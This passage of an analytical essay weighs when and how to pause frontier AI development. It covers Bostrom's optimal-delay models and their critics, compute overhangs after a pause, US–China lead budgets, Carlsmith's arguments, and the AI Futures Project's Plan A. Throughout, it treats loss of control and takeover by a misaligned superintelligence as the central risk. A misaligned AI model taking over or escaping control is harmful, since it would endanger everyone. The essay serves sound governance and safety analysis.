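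People can also launch it later, when safety research has made it less dangerous. Let p be the chance that a launch today kills everyone and r the rate at which research lowers that chance. The yearly death rate is m = 1/40 before a launch and n = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If people wait t years, their average remaining life is

E(t) = [1 − exp(−mt)] / m + exp(−mt) × [1 − p × exp(−rt)] / n.

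The part before the plus sign counts the years people live while they wait. The rest is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The best wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p × (m + r) / (m − n)],

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and halves every year, so r = 0.693. Then

t* = (1/0.693) × ln(0.2 × 0.718 / 0.0243) ≈ 2.6 years.

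By then the risk has fallen to 3.4 percent. About 6 percent of people have died in the meantime, but average remaining life is 1,271 years, compared with 1,120 for an immediate launch. Waiting ten years would reduce it to 1,099, because 22 percent of people would die before the launch and the later years would reduce the risk very little.

Bostrom gives these best waits for other inputs:

| Risk falls each year by | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
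|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When research is fast, a short wait is enough, and when it is very slow, waiting usually gains too little to be worthwhile. Waits are longest when research moves at an intermediate speed and the initial risk is high.

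Gan's fitted productivity of 8.3 percent a month equals 64 percent a year. With that rate and an initial risk of 75 percent, the formula gives a wait of 3.4 years, more than three times the lead he allows. The comparison is rough, because in the formula all the danger comes at launch. Still, someone who accepts these estimates of the danger and counts only the lives of existing people could want a longer delay than a safety-minded regulator can get.

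### Why the estimates move so much

Bostrom then adds further assumptions. The table follows two cases, both with an initial risk of 50 percent.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | None |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | None |
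| Each extra year adds less value than the one before | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

With discounting, 1,400 years of life after launch are worth only about 33 of today's years, while the 40 years people already expect are worth 18. Because the first figure is less than twice the second, launching isn't justified at a 50 percent risk. If life after launch is twice as good, the 1,400 years are worth 65 and the risk looks attractive again. A small change in values can thus change the recommended wait by decades when safety progress is slow. The wait barely changes when progress is fast. If the risk starts at 50 percent and halves each year, the wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under all four sets of assumptions.

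The best delay also varies from person to person. In the case above, the formula gives a wait of eight months for someone with ten years left to live and 3.2 years for someone with 60. Bostrom expects people who are old, ill or poor to generally prefer an earlier launch, and notes that giving their interests extra weight would shorten the best delay for society.

### Moving quickly to AGI, then pausing

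The calculations so far assume that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom's multiphase model instead includes the burst of progress he expects once researchers have AGI to study. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 10 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 10 percent for five more years, and 2 percent after that.

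If the risk is 20 percent today, it falls to 11.8 percent by the time AGI arrives and to 8.2 percent after the 0.3 years of fastest progress. The best pause ends at that point, because waiting another year would cut the risk only to 6.2 percent, which is too little to make up for a year of deaths and discounting. If the risk is 50 percent today, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, and if it is 80 percent, the best pause lasts three years.

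If people can also speed up the approach to AGI, the best plan with a 20 percent risk is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch is about 10.5 percent instead of 8.2 percent, but the launch comes four years earlier. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet seen, and on developers being willing and able to stop when they reach AGI. Developers who hurry and then fail to pause face the higher risk without the research that was supposed to reduce it.

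Tests can also change the best length for a pause. In another version, nobody knows the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. In the five-year scenario, using the test results lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. If AGI already exists at the start and later progress happens at the same rates, using the results shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years. These findings support the case for limits that respond to evidence.

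### Objections to Bostrom's accounting

The most important objection is that the model gives no weight to future generations, who would lose everything through extinction but little through a few years' delay. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) studies a similar choice for someone who wants humanity to survive. The only reason for that person not to wait is that something else might cause extinction first. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year and the risk from AI falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk reaches about 1 percent. If we replace the 0.1 percent with an individual's 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying, the best time is when the AI risk reaches about 19 percent. Much of the disagreement about acceptable risk comes from this choice between the survival of humanity and the survival of the people now alive.

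Bostrom replied to critics that he doesn't endorse counting only the interests of people alive today. He wanted to work out what one plausible part of a wider moral view implies, and he thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all future people equally. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. Even modest concern for them would justify a longer wait. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait 8.3 years instead of 2.6 in the case with a 20 percent risk that halves every year. The risk at launch would then fall from 3.4 percent to under 0.1 percent.

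Others question the promised 1,400 years of life. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but replied that his fuller models don't depend on it. Indeed, at a 3 percent discount rate, 1,400 years are worth 32.6 years and an endless life only 33.3. A much smaller gain in life expectancy would matter more. If superintelligence raised it only from 40 to 60 years, the highest risk worth taking in a choice between building it now and never building it would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent.

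Medicine might also help people live longer before AGI arrives. If it lowers death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds by then, the best pause in the five-year scenario with a 50 percent risk lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.1. Bostrom includes this as a separate case without estimating how likely it is, so his main tables leave out a possible benefit of waiting.

Consent is harder to put into a formula. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but a company launching superintelligence would be gambling with everyone's life. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that such a decision needs the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. He also doubts that most people would accept anything like these risks for a much longer life. Many care about their descendants and humanity, which a count of their own life-years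 leaves out.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he told a critic that the 97 percent figure is not a claim about what is acceptable. Häggström considers these disclaimers inadequate because policymakers may use the results anyway. His objection is fair for the surgery comparison, which sounds like advice. But a government that rejects the model still has to decide how much weight to give deaths during a delay.

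### Accepting extinction risk for economic growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best running time depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and the planner can tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

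Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. A planner can switch it off, which ends both the growth and the danger. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at first, and this ratio rises as people get richer. The planner should switch AI off when the ratio reaches ten, because the harm from a 1 percent chance of losing everything then cancels out the benefit of 10 percent more consumption.

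If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. People are then 55 times richer if they survive, but there is a 33 percent chance that everyone dies. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), the planner stops after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4.4 percent. So a modest disagreement about how much rich people gain from becoming richer changes the acceptable risk more than sevenfold.

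The prospect of longer life strengthens the case for AI because people who already have plenty of goods may still want more years to enjoy them. A pause is easier to justify than the permanent stop in this example because growth resumes afterward. A one-month pause leaves people about 0.8 percent poorer at each later date than they would have been without it. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, that loss is as bad as a 0.14 percent chance of extinction.

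### How much risk one month must remove

A month of delay is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of catastrophe > cost of the month / what a catastrophe would destroy.

For the life-years of existing people, without discounting, Bostrom's formula for E(t) gives a required reduction of

[m × (1 − P) − n] / 12,

where P is the risk still ahead. The factor 1 − P appears because people lose the benefits of an earlier launch only if the launch would have gone well. At P = 20 percent, this is (0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007) / 12 = 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points.

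The table compares four valuations with what a one-month pause achieves at the start of takeoff in Gan's model, at the usual safety share. The valuation for services assumes that a catastrophe destroys the whole five-year value. The one for growth uses the inputs from the example above, and the one for humanity's survival assumes that other extinction risks are 0.1 percent a year. All entries are in percentage points.

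| | 5% risk ahead | 20% risk ahead | 75% risk ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reduction needed if what counts is:** | | | |
| Five years of AI services | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Economic growth | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Life-years of people alive today | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Humanity's survival | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| **Reduction achieved if safety research is:** | | | |
| As productive as Gan's fitted value | 0.39 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
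| A tenth as productive | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

At the fitted productivity, the month's benefit outweighs the progress given up under every valuation in the table. For someone counting the life-years of existing people, this holds as long as the starting risk is above about 2.5 percent. If safety research is only a tenth as productive, the month still lowers risk, but not enough to justify the lost progress for that person when the starting risk is 5 or 20 percent. Someone concerned only with humanity's survival would still accept the month.

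Counting services over a short horizon can reverse the answer. If only two years of services count and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, a month of delay must reduce that risk by 3.8 percentage points to be worthwhile, more than twice the reduction it achieves. The required reduction is probably even larger, because a catastrophe late in takeoff would come after customers had already received many of those services.

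The survival figures are uncertain for another reason. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, once used a median expert estimate of 19 percent for the risk of extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. The other 14 points amount to just under 0.2 percent a year, which would nearly double the required reduction. On the other hand, Häggström recalls a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives. By that estimate, a twentieth of that reduction would make up for all the deaths during a month's delay.

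Counting life-years may also make delay look too attractive here, because the comparison assumes that any loss of control over AI would kill everyone. Bostrom thinks many people might survive a misaligned superintelligence. If a takeover killed half of humanity but the survivors still gained the 1,400 years, it would destroy half as many life-years, and each month of delay would have to remove at least twice as much risk to be worthwhile. If the survivors kept only their ordinary 40 years, the required reduction would barely change, because nearly all the extra life would still be lost.

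The required reductions in risk also give the trigger rules their ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the harm from losing a month of progress. At a 20 percent risk, a required reduction of 0.16 percentage points a month means that a catastrophe is as bad as losing about 620 months of progress. The figure is about 360 months when counting five years of services, and 15,000 when counting only humanity's survival.

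Each further month of a pause removes less risk than the one before. With a starting risk of 75 percent and the fitted productivity, the twelfth month still removes about 2.6 points, far more than any valuation in the table requires. With a starting risk of 5 percent, it removes only 0.16 points, but someone counting existing people's life-years would now need a reduction of 0.20 points to justify that month. That person would end the pause after about nine months.

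## Spending a limited lead and avoiding a rush afterwards

A country that slows its AI companies loses ground to rivals that don't slow theirs. If it pauses too early, it can use up its lead before its AI reaches the danger threshold, where caution matters most. Suppose a country with a 12-month lead pauses for a year when its companies are ten months from the threshold. When they resume, a rival has caught up, and the country's companies are still ten months from the threshold.

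The companies may also resume faster than before, because chips and ideas have accumulated in the meantime. This accumulation is called an *overhang*.

### How much time the United States could spend

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the US led China by about four to eight months. It estimated that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, so they would also slow down if they had less to copy.

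The table shows how many months of lead would remain for later dangers after an early pause.

| Length of the early pause | If the lead is worth 4 months | If it is worth 8 months | If it is worth 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 months | None (2 months behind) | 2 | 6 |
| 9 months | None (5 months behind) | None (1 month behind) | 3 |

Running at half speed uses up one month of lead every two months. A government that can't rule out the lowest estimate of its lead therefore has little to use early, whether it slows AI development or pauses it.

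This budget may be too pessimistic, because a leading country can rebuild its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, and the model fits them only if 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. The next table uses Gan's equations to show how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader halted halfway through the capability range.

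| What the leader did at the start of takeoff | Follower's catch-up time at the halfway point |
|---|---|
| Did not pause | 10.9 months |
| Paused for 6 months, then gave research its usual half of compute | 10.4 months |
| Paused for 6 months, then resumed at its original pace | 8.9 months |

The six-month early pause shortens the leader's later lead by only half a month to two months. At equal capability, the leader's own research is more than seven times as fast as the follower's, so the gap widens again once the leader resumes. But this depends on the follower being weak at original research. Gan finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months, so a six-month pause would end with the follower ahead.

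### The case for saving delay

In an online discussion, one researcher treated delay as a limited resource and asked when it was best to use it. The researcher thought a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. A pause might be ten times as valuable once AI could help solve the problems the pause was meant to address, so the researcher preferred an international pause in two years to an immediate one.

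A participant in the 2023 debate among effective altruists had made a similar case about "crunch time", the period shortly before companies deploy AI that could cause an existential catastrophe. The participant argued that it would be excellent for all the leading companies to slow down together during crunch time, but harmful for them to do so in 2023, because they would use up their lead and could do less later. On this view, a short US moratorium would be followed by faster progress, with more of the leading companies outside the United States.

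Governments can follow this advice only if they recognize crunch time. The participant expected to see it coming about a year ahead. One commenter asked for criteria for recognizing it, and another thought crunch time had already begun. A year's warning looks optimistic now that AI research has accelerated faster than forecasters expected.

Delay late in takeoff has another disadvantage if the rival keeps racing. In Gan's model, a monthly risk ceiling and a minimum age for research models both make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but make a catastrophe more likely overall. They hold the leader back when capability is already high, which lets the follower catch up and build a very dangerous model of its own. Minimum compute shares spread the delay over more of takeoff. Saving delay for the end therefore works better for countries that slow down together than for one that slows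 down alone.

### The case for starting early

A government that plans to pause later may never do so. The AI Futures Project warns that the government might change its mind, or that AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that Automated Coder has arrived. If only one pause is politically possible and a late one would be three times as valuable as an early one, pausing early is still better when the late pause has less than a one-in-three chance of happening.

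Starting early also gives officials practice and sets a precedent. But a commenter on *AI pause the case for ASAP* doubted that an early pause would be much of a trial run. The commenter thought Covid had taught scientists useful lessons but had probably made the public less willing to accept pandemic measures again. *We're Not Ready* warned that if people came to think pause advocates had "cried wolf", AI might progress much faster than it otherwise would have, amid a more intense international race.

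A mild start uses much less of the lead than a full pause. Slowing development by a tenth for a year uses 1.2 months of lead, and auditing how companies use their compute need not use any. Officials would still learn how to inspect a company and settle disputes, which they cannot learn well in the middle of a crisis.

American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state, so if they race ahead, China could obtain superhuman AI soon after they build it. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing capabilities while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters. An early slowdown could plausibly have this effect, but only if the companies actually improve security during it. A government could make that a condition of letting them speed up again.

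### How a pause can lead to a rush

During a pause, factories keep making chips. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a company has four times as much compute after a 12-month pause. If it again uses half of its compute for capability research, that research is twice as fast as before, because speed grows with the square root of compute. The company reaches the first new level 12 months late but finishes takeoff only 5.2 months late.

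The table, calculated from Gan's equations, shows how many months the company spends in each part of the capability range.

| Part of the capability range | No pause | After a 12-month pause at the start |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Second quarter | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Third quarter | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Last quarter | 1.0 | 0.7 |

This rush is why an early pause can lower the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. While the company waits, its weak starting model adds only 0.028 to cumulative hazard. Afterward, the company operates each stronger model for less time, which reduces cumulative hazard by 0.201. Together, these changes lower cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 1.213 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 70.3 percent.

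If the pause starts later, the company spends the year with a more dangerous model, but the pause avoids about the same amount of hazard afterward. A pause that starts after month 12.8 therefore raises the risk.

The result also depends on how speed affects step hazard, the danger of advancing to stronger models. Gan assumes that doubling the speed doubles the monthly hazard. The company also spends half as long on each advance, so the total hazard stays the same. But testers and governments don't respond faster just because a company moves faster. At twice the speed, the company gains twice as much new capability during a two-week test, so the monthly hazard could more than double.

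A modest change in how step hazard depends on speed reverses Gan's result. If monthly step hazard instead grows with the square of speed, and equals Gan's value at the original speed, the rush adds 0.287 to cumulative hazard. The same pause then raises the risk from 75 to about 78 percent. The pause stops helping once step hazard grows faster than roughly the 1.6th power of speed. Nobody knows the true relationship, so a policy designer should not count a rush as a benefit.

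Gan's calculation also omits ideas that build up during a pause. Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If algorithms kept improving at that rate during a one-year pause, the same compute would be 2.8 times as effective when training resumed.

However, there may be fewer new chips than Gan assumes. Some people argue that AI companies would order fewer chips if they could not train larger models. Others reply that demand for existing models would keep orders high. The overhang would probably be larger if companies used all their compute to serve customers during a pause than if the pause also reduced their revenue.

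### One company, one country or several

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026, argues that humanity could lose control of AI if companies don't have time at each stage to make the next generation safe. Even if AI does most of the safety research, that research will take time. He therefore thinks we should at least prepare ways to slow AI development, in case stronger evidence emerges that slowing down is necessary.

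He calls it "burning a lead" when a single company slows down without falling behind. A company could also drop out of the race and publish safety research instead, even if others continue. A company can start either one without anyone else's agreement, but neither can stop a less careful competitor.

| Who slows down | Time available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Its lead over other companies | Its competitors continue |
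| One country | About a year for the United States | Foreign rivals continue |
| The leading AI countries | Years, perhaps decades | Cheating, or a race if the agreement fails |

Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though still fairly pessimistic about it. Aviation regulators can ground unsafe planes without building any themselves, and an AI regulator could likewise approve or stop each new stage of development. Companies would still compete, and the regulator would not control any powerful AI.

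Avoiding a rush is harder between countries, though perhaps not as hard as people assume. Carlsmith objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. He supposes that the risk of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. We also assume, using invented numbers, that the country values a world it leads at 1, a shared one at 0.7 and one its rival leads at 0.4.

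If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the country should hold back too. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the country should rush if it has a reasonable chance of winning. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. A government that assumes its rival will cheat can therefore start a race by rushing, even if the rival would have held back.

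But the cooperative outcome depends on what leaders believe. A country that valued the shared world at less than about 0.56 would rush either way, and a country that didn't believe AI was dangerous might too.

Carlsmith also takes several objections seriously:

- Research on algorithms is hard to police. If algorithms keep improving at the present rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch a paused leader in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would need about four and a half.
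- To approve the next stage, international inspectors might need to see a company's most valuable secrets, and some of them might pass these to a rival.
- Strong enforcement could concentrate power in one government or one joint project.
- Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states.

He thinks controls on compute could still prevent anyone from building world-threatening AI for at least a few years, which he considers the most valuable years for safety research. He is much less confident that a pause could last decades. He rejects the view that people worried about AI should abandon technical safety work and campaign only for a ban.

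Gan finds that an agreement becomes harder to sustain even while both countries obey it. Their compute keeps growing, so a follower that secretly resumed development would reach the frozen frontier sooner. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. In his example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating is worth its cost only while the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond, which is no longer the case after 18.9 months. If the two countries also commit to safety research that each can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start.

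These dates depend on assumptions about national interests and the rate of compute growth, but they suggest that a long agreement needs either inspection that improves over time or a limit on how much compute accumulates.

### Plan A and its unused compute

The most detailed proposal for an international slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. The group describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

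*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists four principles: buy time, publish frontier AI research, let more companies and countries reach the frontier, and make progress reversible. Companies would publish how they train their models but keep the weights secret. Countries would declare their compute so that others could inspect it.

In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said the fourth principle is necessary because, if the agreement failed after compute had grown tenfold or a hundredfold, the resumed race would be much faster than if no one had paused.

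Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how fast the race could become. In the scenario, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times as fast. An acceleration that would have taken a year could therefore take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. Gan's square-root rule gives a smaller effect, but research would still be 100 times as fast by 2040.

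Plan A lets compute grow because more compute can make AI safer. A company with plenty of chips can use a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, adds that inspectors can monitor chips more easily than algorithms, because algorithms can leak to secret projects.

The plan relies on *mutually assured compute destruction* to limit the danger. American companies would build their new data centers in Mongolia, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If the agreement failed, these data centers would be destroyed, leaving each side with a smaller reserve of compute, roughly in proportion to what it had before.

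Forethought doubts that this would work. By 2040, inspectors might need to detect cheating within hours, and a cheater might copy its models elsewhere before the other country destroyed its data centers. The other country might also choose not to respond. China, for example, might leave American data centers alone to protect its own, just as nuclear deterrence keeps each side from attacking for fear of being attacked. An effective response would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy.

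Forethought tentatively prefers to cap hardware and improve AI slowly through better software. If relying on software proved unsafe, countries could add chips later, whereas it would be very hard to persuade them to destroy valuable data centers. But software can leak, and the most efficient designs may be the hardest to monitor. The argument for capping hardware first is strong if the agreement might fail, because a cap leaves less unused compute behind.

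*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports that one Plan A author sees about a 50 percent chance that an international agreement like the plan's fails or seriously degrades in its first ten years, which is nearly 7 percent a year at a constant rate. The article also estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future if countries carry out the ten-year plan well, 50 percent with a crude slowdown based only on strict compute caps, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are personal judgments, but they show how much the plan depends on competent execution.

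Getting that far is also unlikely. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Axios' *First look* lists a gridlocked Congress and tension with China among the obstacles. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains inspection and destruction in detail but has no procedure for making decisions. A permanent pause would not avoid these problems. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the plan's argument that such a pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, after which the race would resume.

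### Ending a slowdown without a surge

A regulator can prevent a rush by limiting how much compute companies use for capability research when they resume. In Gan's scenario, companies usually use half of their compute for this research. The table shows the share that would restore the original pace after a pause.

| Length of the pause | Share of compute that restores the original pace |
|---|---|
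| 6 months | 25% |
| 12 months | 12.5% |
| 24 months | 3.1% |
| 36 months | 0.8% |

Avoiding a rush after a pause can reduce risk substantially if safety research works. Gan considers two pauses of about 12 months that both move research compute to safety. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the company then follows its original path a year late, and 20 percent if it resumes with half of its compute in capability research. Most of the difference comes from the rush, which leaves the company less time for safety research as it builds stronger models. The second pause also starts 1.5 months later, but by his formulas this adds less than one percentage point.

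The longer a pause lasts, the harder it is to control the exit from it. After two years, the share of chips that companies may use for research is smaller than the 6 percent error auditors might make in checking that use. Better algorithms would require an even smaller share. After a long pause, a regulator would do better to limit the total number of chips available for research, or to slow the growth of compute during the pause itself.

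Carlsmith recommends controls at every level of development instead of a single pause after which the race resumes. A company would have to show that its next model was safe enough before building it, and then meet the same requirement for the model after that. If unapproved projects were catching up, the regulator could relax the standard, because further delay would then achieve less. He opposes very high absolute standards, such as formal proof of safety, because waiting has its own dangers.

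A controlled exit also uses up some lead. In the earlier calculation, a leader that resumed at its original pace after a six-month pause had 8.9 months of lead at the halfway point, compared with 10.4 if it rushed. The AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up if Chinese dominance became imminent. But a government that keeps companies paused until then would have strong reasons to lift every limit at once. The government should let them resume gradually while it still has some lead.

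An agreement with China could remove much of this pressure if both countries raised their limits on the same schedule. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. The two governments would need to agree on terms for resuming before either pauses, because the country that is behind gains from every month the leader stays paused.
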